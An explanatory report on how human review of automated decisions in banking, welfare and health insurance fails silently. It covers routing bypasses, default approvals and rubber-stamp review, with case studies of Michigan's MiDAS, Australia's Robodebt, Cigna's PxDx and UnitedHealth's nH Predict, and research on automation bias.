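# When human review of AI-assisted decisions fails: undetected lapses, how they are found, and why regulators penalise them

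## What is a human oversight checkpoint, and what is a silent failure?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person monitors what a system does, judges its results and can step in. Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use software to score people, recommend decisions about them and, in some cases, make those decisions. Many rely on an employee to check the result. A checkpoint is a step where a person is assigned to examine a case before the outcome takes effect.

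A silent failure occurs when a checkpoint stops working but the process around it keeps running and raises no alarm. Decisions still come out, customers still receive their letters, and the file may still carry a reviewer's name.

### One loan application

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed electrician applies online for a €12,000 loan to replace her van, and her application goes through seven stages.

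1. The bank gathers data: her form, her credit file and twelve months of transactions from her current account.
2. A model turns the data into a score, in her case an estimated 9% chance that she will default.
3. A routing rule sorts the application. Loans under €5,000 with a score below 3% go through automatically. Everything else goes to a credit officer, and any score above 8% arrives with a proposed refusal.
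4. The credit officer, who is the reviewer, opens the file and can confirm the refusal, overturn it or ask for more documents.
5. The officer's choice becomes the decision, and the bank's system marks the loan as refused or approved.
6. The bank sends the applicant a notice with its main reasons.
7. She can appeal, and a second employee then looks at the case afresh.

The checkpoint is stage 4. Suppose the proposed refusal is a mistake because the electrician opened a second account in March and her customers began to pay into it. Her income rose, but in the data it seems to collapse. An officer who reads the transactions will notice regular transfers from an unknown account and ask about them.

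Real banks describe a split between automatic and human decisions similar to the one in this example. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 of the banks it supervises, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the models support human decision-makers, though banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. These are the banks' own accounts, which the ECB did not assess.

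### Where a human check can sit

A check at stage 4 is the last one that can stop the mistaken refusal before it reaches the applicant. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on oversight of systems in operation for this reason. It describes this as the critical window in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

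Live monitoring tracks the overall flow of cases. A supervisor at the bank might see on a dashboard that refusals of self-employed applicants have doubled since the morning, suspect a broken data feed and pause the system. The pause protects people who apply that afternoon, but not those who already have their letters, and a single odd file like the electrician's will not show up on the chart. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monitoring, which means detecting a problem, from intervening, which means overwriting a decision, changing the inputs or handing the problem to someone who can. A supervisor who has a dashboard but no way to pause the system can only monitor.

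Checks after a decision can correct errors and help the bank learn from them. But if the bank re-examines a random 2% of its refusals each month, there is a 98% chance that the electrician's file won't be included. The EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened by the time a sample is checked, and that people outside the sample may live with errors that nobody finds. An appeal would cover her case, but only if she suspects a mistake and has the energy to contest it. By then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate.

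People use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these arrangements. The banks in the ECB's workshops interpreted it differently, and for some it meant only that an employee explained a credit decision to a customer who asked, which prevents nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase hides what the person actually does. They would rather ask who takes part, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. Timing also matters in law. In draft guidance of March 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) counts human involvement only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*).

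### "Meaningful" and "effective"

In September 2025, the EDPS defined two words that recur in almost every text on human oversight. "Meaningful" oversight means that a person takes an active part and makes the system's decisions better, so it is more than a formality or a symbolic gesture. "Effective" oversight has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" by averting or reducing harm and making results fairer and decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The EDPS adds that its paper offers no legal interpretation.

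The definitions overlap because each depends on whether decisions improve, which makes them awkward to apply to a single case. If an officer spends twenty minutes on a sound refusal and confirms it, she has improved nothing, yet few people would call her review a formality. The definitions fit better over many cases, such as a year of her reviews, where the test is whether she changed the decisions that needed changing. Faas and colleagues instead emphasise ability, and consider oversight effective when the people doing it can detect inadequate outputs and intervene appropriately. An organisation can test for that ability without waiting for a harmful case.

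### Loud and silent failures

If the bank's scoring service crashes at ten in the morning, applications pile up, officers have nothing to review, customers call, and by half past ten an engineer is working on the problem. This is a loud failure. It costs money and annoys people, but staff notice it because work stops for everyone downstream.

A silent failure stops nobody's work. It takes two forms.

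In a bypass, a case takes effect without reaching a reviewer. Someone at the bank edits the routing rule so that officers see only refusals above €15,000, perhaps meaning to apply the change to another product. The model's refusal of the electrician is now sent to her without an officer seeing it, even though the officers review the files they do receive as carefully as before. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues more generally that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, because oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers, so it supports the point about routing but does not show how well people review what they receive.

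In a nominal review, a person receives the file but signs it off without examining it closely enough for the review to change the outcome. The credit officer has 140 files that day. She opens the electrician's, sees "9%, refuse", and confirms the refusal within nine seconds. She may be tired or in a hurry, or she may trust the score too much, a tendency known as automation bias. A real example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare claims and issued debt notices from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that investigations found many employees processed them without proper review.

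A decision that took effect after either failure is an unreviewed decision, whether or not it was correct.

Both forms can come from the same shortage of reviewer time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) multiplies the number of outputs that need review by the time each takes at the required depth, and compares the result with the reviewer time available. If the result is larger, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a thinner review. The bank's four officers, with six hours each, have 1,440 minutes a day, enough to review 96 files properly at 15 minutes a file. If 192 arrive, the bank must slow the intake, leave half of them unread or give each one seven and a half minutes. This part of Naito's model is only arithmetic, but the model as a whole is theoretical and he has not calibrated it against any real institution.

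*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) places such cases in a wider class of quiet failures, which people overlook because they look like ordinary operation, and which weaken the mechanisms that would have caught errors. Its term "fictional human oversight" covers arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. Nominal review is somewhat broader, since it also includes the officer who had the time and authority but did not use them. The article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common these failures are.

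### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose the credit officer is ill and the electrician's file waits in her queue until a 48-hour timer runs out. In a fail-open process, the system then issues the proposed refusal without review, while in a fail-closed process the file stays there until a person acts on it.

The terms come from engineering and computer security. *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a product as failing open when an error makes it fall back to a less secure state than others available to it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the counterpart, *fail secure*, as a way of shutting down functions that prevents the loss of a secure state. Wilson and colleagues raise much the same question about decision systems when they ask whether the machine acts unless someone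 halts it or needs a positive instruction to act.

Failing closed can also cause harm. The electrician needs a van, and a loan application left undecided for three weeks may be no more use to her than a refusal. Under the NIST entry, a system can fail secure and the failure can still do damage. The safe state is also not always obvious. If software has frozen a customer's account on suspicion of fraud and the reviewer is absent, "hold everything" means that the customer cannot pay the rent. The organisation has to decide in advance which default does less harm. The ECB found that few banks had explicit fallback procedures even for failures of the AI itself. The others relied on their ordinary controls for model risk.

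A fail-closed design reliably makes a missing review noticeable, because unreviewed files accumulate, applicants complain, and someone asks where the officer is. It does not reveal a nominal review, because the gate opens on any confirmation, including a click made after nine seconds.

### Two questions about one decision

The outcome of an automated decision can be right or wrong whether or not the organisation followed the process it had promised or the law required. Discussions of automated decisions often confuse the outcome with the process.

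| | Reviewed | Unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | The officer reads the file and confirms a sound decision. | Nobody examines the file, and the decision happens to be sound. |
| Wrong outcome | The officer reads the file and misjudges it. | The error goes out with no one having looked for it. |

An officer who studies the electrician's transactions carefully and still draws the wrong conclusion has made a mistake, but the checkpoint worked, because the officer reviewed the case. Even careful reviewers make mistakes, so an organisation that never finds errors in reviewed decisions has reason to doubt that it is counting them properly.

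The "right but unreviewed" cell usually contains the most decisions, which makes the failure hard to detect. If a model is right 95 times in 100 and a bypass lets 2,000 applications through without review in a month, about 1,900 of those decisions will be correct. The people who received them have no reason to complain, and the bank's figures for defaults and complaints barely change. A broken checkpoint is therefore harder to notice when the model is good than when it is bad. The bank also cannot tell which 1,900 decisions are correct without doing the reviews it skipped.

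A failure of review can matter even when the decision was correct and harmed nobody. Financial auditing already treats controls this way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing internal controls, the severity of a weakness does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred. It depends on how large a misstatement could be and whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the controls would let one through. A control can still count as effective if it occasionally deviates. By that standard, one file that slips past an officer is a deviation, while a routing rule that diverts every refusal under €15,000 is a weakness from its first day, even before it produces a wrong letter. In data protection, the ICO's *What is ADM?*, another part of the 2026 draft guidance, likewise states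 that the risks of automated decisions can concern process as well as outcome.

### Why the records look alike

When the officer confirms the electrician's refusal, the bank's system stores her user name, the time and the word "confirmed", whether she spent twenty minutes reading the file or nine seconds. A log of when she opened the file helps a little, but a file can be open while nobody is reading it. Even a bypass can leave a complete record if an overnight job closes expired files under the team's shared account.

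Auditors have faced this problem with managers who sign off monthly figures. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the audit regulator PCAOB, warns that a signature by itself gives "little or no evidence" that the review worked. It adds that an auditor may not infer that a control is effective merely because other tests found no misstatements.

The decisions themselves are no more revealing. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be performing well or the review may be ceremonial. An officer who reads nothing will confirm every file, but a careful officer will often do the same. If 5% of the model's proposals are wrong and she catches every one, she will still have nothing to change on about 36% of days on which she reviews 20 files. If only 0.5% are wrong, she will get through 100 files without a change about 61% of the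 time.

Software development provides some real data on this, although the work reviewed was code, not decisions about people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with a human approval and no comment stayed near 50%, so counting only those approvals would not have revealed the decline. As a proportion of all human reviews, approvals without comments rose from a little over half to about 70%. These figures do not prove that reviewers stopped looking, because a reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without comment.

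The number of errors found can fall as review gets worse, which looks like an improvement. In Naito's notation, *V* outputs with an error rate *p* and a detection rate *d* yield *Vpd* errors that the institution finds and *Vp*(1 − *d*) that it misses. Suppose the bank handles 100 files a day, 5% of them wrong, and its officers catch 80% of the errors. They correct four a day and miss one. If the volume doubles with the same staff and the detection rate drops to 20%, they correct two a day and miss eight. The bank's correction log then shows half as many errors as before, and a manager who reads only the log could reasonably conclude that the model had improved.

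## How do decisions get past a checkpoint without being reviewed?

An engineer who adjusts a routing rule or a manager who sets a timer may accidentally let decisions bypass review. A bypass can happen in at least six ways, and a single process can contain several of them.

### Cases that never join the queue

Routing thresholds are the most direct cause of unreviewed decisions. A bank that cannot review every decision sends only some to people, often those with the model's lowest confidence scores. Suppose the model makes 10,000 decisions a month and the bank sends the 1,500 with the lowest scores to credit officers. If 20% of those are wrong, but only 2% of the other 8,500, the officers receive 300 errors, and the other 170, more than a third of the total, take effect without review.

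A bank can let some cases through automatically where the law allows it. This becomes a bypass when the rule lets through cases that the bank is supposed to review, perhaps because someone raised the threshold to shorten a queue. The officers' figures don't reveal the problem because the officers still clear every file they receive, and the shorter queue looks like good management.

Designers may also assume that the software will refer any case it cannot handle to a person, which the EDPS lists as a common mistake about automated decisions. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may still decide a case if nobody has built a way to hand it over. The EDPS gives the example of welfare software, which should alert an employee when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. In Michigan and Australia, conflicts of this kind led to automatic findings against the claimant.

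Faults between systems can have the same effect without any change to the rule. The model often runs in one program while the reviewers work in another, and a message carries each case across. Suppose a supplier's update renames the code "REFER" to "MANUAL". The review program does not recognise the new code and files the case as needing no action, so the letter goes out without review. Neither program logs an error, since one sent its message and the other processed it. The reviewers do not know the case exists, so they have no reason to look for it. If the fault affects only applications from the mobile app, their workload may fall by a tenth, which they could easily mistake for a quiet week.

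### Cases that leave the queue unread

Default approval, in which the model's proposal goes through automatically when a timer expires, usually starts as a customer-service measure. A bank that promises an answer within two days does not want one slow officer to keep applicants waiting.

Suppose the officers can review 100 files a day and 110 arrive. The backlog grows by ten files a day and reaches 200, or two days' work, after 20 days. From then on, the timer releases about ten files a day unread because they have reached the 48-hour limit, and the backlog stays at 200. Without the timer, it would have kept growing until a manager had to hire people or slow the intake. By stopping that growth, the timer removes the only visible sign that the bank is short of reviewers.

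In bulk sign-off, a reviewer approves many decisions at once from a list, for example by ticking one box to select 400 proposed refusals and confirming them together. The function is harmless for tasks such as correcting the same misspelt street name in 400 records. When it is used for decisions about people, it produces 400 separate approvals, and only someone who compared the timestamps would notice that the reviewer gave them all at once. Bulk sign-off is on the border between a bypass and a nominal review, but "bypass" is the better description when the reviewer sees only rows in a list and opens no files, because she has not examined the cases themselves.

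### Review that comes too late or exists only on paper

Some organisations review every decision, but only after it has taken effect. For example, a housing office's payment program might stop tenants' benefits on the first of the month, and an employee might check those cases on the fifteenth, when she has time. Even if she works carefully and reverses many of the decisions, the tenants' rent was due on the third. The office can truthfully report that it reviews 100% of its decisions, and no one will see that the reviews came two weeks late unless they compare the dates.

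A redesign can also remove the human review stage while the policy document still describes it. The project team rebuilds the workflow, the legal department maintains the policy, and it may be nobody's job to compare the two. Auditors and customers may not raise the alarm because they rely on the document. Auditors find the policy compliant, and customers who read it assume that a person has looked at their case. In the lawsuits against the American insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, the claims that courts have allowed to proceed depend heavily on documents promising that medical staff would make the decisions.

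### Michigan: a fraud finding by default

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. One of its functions was to detect people who had drawn benefits while earning wages. Bridge Michigan, a news site, reports that MiDAS was designed to operate without human oversight.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the procedure as claimants alleged it. When employers' records did not match what a claimant had reported, the system posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud. People who had found work and no longer collected benefits had little reason to check the account. The finding could cost them the benefits they had received plus a penalty of four times that amount.

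A finding of fraud was approved by default if the claimant did not answer in time. The lack of an answer counted as proof, even though the claimant might not have seen the question, and no employee had to agree with the finding.

Much of the trouble came from averaging wages over a quarter. The agency had quarterly wage figures, but entitlement to benefits depends on what a person earned in each week. Suppose a carpenter earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight. Her wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of the eight weeks she claimed benefits, or $4,000 in all.

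According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), this kind of averaging led to 72% of the findings the agency had reversed by then in one stage of its re-examination. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice. The agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015 and had trained staff make them instead.

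By then MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The state re-examined them in stages:

| Results announced | Cases re-examined | Findings reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, complete review | more than 62,000 | about 44,000 | about 70% |

The first-stage counts come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), an article in a trade-union newspaper. The counts for the complete review come from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The last row appears to include the earlier stages, so adding the rows together would probably count some cases twice.

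The 93% applies only to the first stage, though people often quote it as the error rate of MiDAS. The 70% is a better overall figure, but a reversal meant only that the agency could not support its finding of fraud. It did not prove that the claimant had reported everything correctly. In the averaging cases, the agency reversed its finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which the agency often had difficulty getting. Some of those claimants may have received money they were not entitled to. But a reviewer who had asked for weekly wages before signing would have stopped the findings that rested on the average alone.

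The complete review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, so the right of appeal had not helped any of the roughly 44,000 people whose fraud findings the state eventually withdrew.

In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also agreed to reforms that year. In October 2022, seven years after the automatic decisions stopped, it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. A month later it awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

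### Australia: Robodebt

Robodebt, run by Australia's Department of Human Services, used averages in much the same way. It compared people's annual income in tax records with the earnings they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 working full-time for half the year and receive benefits for the other half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income appears to be A$1,000 a fortnight, even in the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing and reported that correctly. The scheme treated such differences as undeclared income and calculated debts from them.

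The department had matched tax and benefit data for years before Robodebt, but its compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016 the system sent recipients a letter asking them to explain the mismatch, and at the scheme's height the department started about 20,000 cases a week. If a recipient did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years before, the system used the average instead.

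Robodebt removed a human stage and applied a default when recipients did not respond. Before the redesign, officers inquired into what a person had earned in a given fortnight. Afterwards, recipients had to do that work themselves. Staff were still supposed to validate the debt notices, but without the officers' inquiries they had little to check them against.

The law still based entitlement on income in each fortnight, which an annual average did not show. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government did not concede the point in court until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received a debt notice based on averaged income.

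In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million under a settlement the court approved in that judgment. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after the Royal Commission had uncovered more evidence.

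Averaging gives the correct fortnightly income for someone with a steady wage, so some of the notices may have stated debts of the right amount. The government had no lawful basis for those debts either, because it had not established what the person earned in each fortnight.

In both countries, the system's failures could also look like success. The state expected to collect money from each finding of fraud or debt, so when a program produced more findings than the officers had, it seemed to be working well.

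### Cigna: 300,000 denials and 100 hours

Cigna, a large American health insurer, had doctors sign its claim denials, whereas neither MiDAS nor Robodebt depended on a professional's signature. The dispute over Cigna is about how much review the doctors did before signing.

Patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 allege that its PxDx program, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares claims for payment with preset criteria and picks out treatments that do not match. They say Cigna's doctors then sign off on denying these claims on medical grounds, in batches of hundreds or thousands, without opening the patients' files.

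The patients allege that the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in this way during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the denials would have taken about 100 hours in total, or two and a half working weeks for one person. At five minutes a claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 full-time doctors for the two months. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) also repeats a figure from the original investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, that a single Cigna doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month. At 1.2 seconds each, those denials would have taken 20 hours.

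A doctor can average 1.2 seconds per claim without looking at every claim. If she confirms a batch of 1,000 after 20 minutes, that is her average even if she spent the whole time on three claims and never saw the rest.

ProPublica cited documents for these figures, but they remain allegations that no court has yet tested. Cigna disputes the whole account. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes Cigna calling ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and arguing that the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

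Cigna's health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because medical directors were the ones who used the PxDx algorithm to deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading on 31 March 2025 in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" contradicted the plain language of the plans. He added that a doctor who allegedly spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

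Drozd ruled only on whether the suit could proceed. At that stage a judge generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he did not find that Cigna had done what the patients say. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let some patients continue with the claim that Cigna had breached its duties by handing medical decisions to PxDx. A claim under California's unfair competition law also survived for some of them, Courthouse News reports. The suit can therefore go forward without a finding that Cigna should have paid for any particular treatment.

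Three of the six patients lost their legal claims about PxDx for a different reason. A Cigna medical officer stated that every denial through PxDx produces a separate letter detailing the policy applied, and that these three patients had no such letters on file. They had no evidence to the contrary, and the judge concluded that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is still named. She had received an ordinary denial and, like anyone outside the company, had no direct way to find out how Cigna had reached it.

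Two patients remained in the case by 24 August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on the timetable. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were giving evidence jointly for this case and a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The parties asked the court to set 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients' request to represent a wider class, with further filings on the request until March 2027. They did not ask to move the trial, which was scheduled for 30 November 2027.

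### UnitedHealth: a dispute over who decides

The parties in the case against UnitedHealth disagree about whether any decisions bypassed review. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, such as in a nursing facility, and uses a program named nH Predict to estimate how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar earlier patients. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026), Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, puts the program's database at about six million patients.

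The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs say the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and made employees follow the program's estimates under threat of dismissal.

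UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only physicians can deny coverage at naviHealth. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage. When a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. According to the filing, these physicians decide each case individually and do not rely on nH Predict.

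This arrangement is sensible on paper, since employees can approve coverage quickly but only a physician can deny it. A bypass would require denials that no physician had decided. But according to the same document, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they check whether a patient still needs care, though they use their clinical judgment to decide the final schedule. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage that day, while one with a later review date stays covered for longer. The program could therefore influence who faces a refusal, and when, even if a physician makes every refusal. How much influence it has would depend on how often coordinators depart from its estimates. Potter cites press reports of internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. If employees worked to that target, physicians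 may still have received every case, and the fault would be closer to nominal review than to a bypass.

The widely quoted "90% error rate" of nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation, which UnitedHealth denies, that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Potter adds that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and no one would have looked again at the other 99,800. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest, so the true rate of wrong denials could be far below 90%. It could also be high, and the appeals are not enough to tell which.

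The other number comes from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins cites this finding in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The increase is evidence that something important changed, but naviHealth's staff arrived at the same time as the program, so stricter human reviewers could also have caused it.

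In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue because the company's plan documents told customers that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about care. A court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept to that statement without ruling on anyone's medical needs.

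In March 2026 Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records dating back to January 2017, more than two years before it started using nH Predict. They include documents on how the program works, whether it was meant to replace physicians, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations, and what its internal AI review board did. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that the company must also name the employees involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

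UnitedHealth Group denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, and pointed out that the court had not certified a class. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Potter notes that Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

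### From fixed rules to learned models

MiDAS and Robodebt largely followed fixed rules. They spread one income figure over a period, compared it with another, and acted if the two differed. According to the patients, PxDx also checks claims against preset criteria. Of the four systems, nH Predict is closest to what people now mean by AI, because it bases its estimates on data about past patients.

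Decisions can bypass review in almost the same ways with machine learning as with rule-based software, because the bypasses are in the workflow around the software. When a timer expires, the workflow releases the case whether a rule or a neural network proposed the outcome. For the same reason, the EDPS applies its analysis of human oversight to automated decisions with and without AI.

Errors are harder to repair, though, when they come from a learned model rather than a fixed rule. A bad rule makes the same mistake every time, so once Michigan knew that quarterly averaging was unsound, it could look for the findings that depended on it. Anyone with the carpenter's payslips could also show what had gone wrong. A learned model's errors may have no single cause and can affect people who have little in common, and an estimate such as "17 days" comes without a calculation that anyone can check.

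Learned models also make it riskier to choose which cases people review. They usually produce a score that can serve as a measure of confidence, and organisations may be tempted to send reviewers only the low-confidence cases. The model's output then determines which of its decisions a person examines, and its high-confidence errors are the least likely to reach a reviewer. A fixed rule like Robodebt's gave no such score, so an organisation that wanted to review only some cases would have had to choose them on other grounds, such as the size of the debt.

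Elkins let the plaintiffs have documents about the development and use of nH Predict, but not its data, rules or source code, because she did not consider these relevant to a claim about broken contract terms. The plaintiffs will have to rely mainly on records of how naviHealth's employees used the program to show what part it played.

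## Why do reviewers approve outputs they should have rejected?

Some reviewers approve wrong outputs because they are careless. Others do so because they trust the machine, rarely see it fail, lack time or information, or work for an employer who makes it hard for them to disagree.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The credit officer shows this bias if she notices the regular transfers from an unknown account in the electrician's file but assumes the 9% score already accounts for them.

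In one study, 40 clinicians each examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without, two weeks apart. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. But 132 of the 290 mistakes they still made (45.5%) came from automation bias, meaning that a clinician had made the right diagnosis alone and then gave a wrong one when the AI was wrong.

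The 45.5% is a share of a small number of cases. The clinicians made 8,000 diagnoses with the AI, which misled them 132 times and corrected them 833 times. But when the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it, the clinician gave up the correct diagnosis about a quarter of the time. Clinicians almost never did this when the AI was right, although some may have changed their minds because the scan was hard to read. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and none believed that the AI had misled them.

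So AI can improve decisions overall while human review of it remains weak. Reviewers are there to catch the cases the AI gets wrong, and average accuracy is a poor guide to those cases.

Experienced reviewers can also be misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The knee study also found automation bias among specialists, trainees and non-specialists.

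Later work suggests that better models can make the bias worse. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for a target letter while a mock model drew boxes around letters it had supposedly found. As the model's accuracy rose, people did better overall but also accepted a box around the wrong letter more often. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found a related effect among professional recruiters. Those who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, and the more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

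Reviewers may not notice that they have stopped checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the automatic tests missed. Participants often missed these hidden defects too, while feeling highly confident. Many had done some checking, but it was too general to reveal the defect. In earlier interviews for the same project, one regular user of AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

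### When reviewers distrust the machine

People do not always defer to AI, and hiring experiments have produced very different results. In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five had equal credentials, with names and memberships that hinted at their race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* explains that participants first chose without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The figure in the title of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, comes from research of this kind.

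The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found much less deference in a larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already completed a test, either adding up numbers or deciding how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

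About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

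Although the professionals distrusted the AI and often went against its advice, they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles when they worked without AI, but favoured men when they used the generic AI. The advice therefore moved their choices in a discriminatory direction. A bank can't assume that its officers are overturning the right proposals just because they overturn many.

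Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly taken from company reports by an AI. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors, including four in the last seven figures, which were the only ones scored. Participants with a less favourable view of AI rejected more figures, including some correct ones, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which cites the experiment, notes that the strength of automation bias depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

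Fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey about their attitudes. The researchers also could not assign people to like or dislike AI, so sceptics may differ from others in ways that also make them better at checking tables. Still, the result is a reason not to choose reviewers for their enthusiasm about the software.

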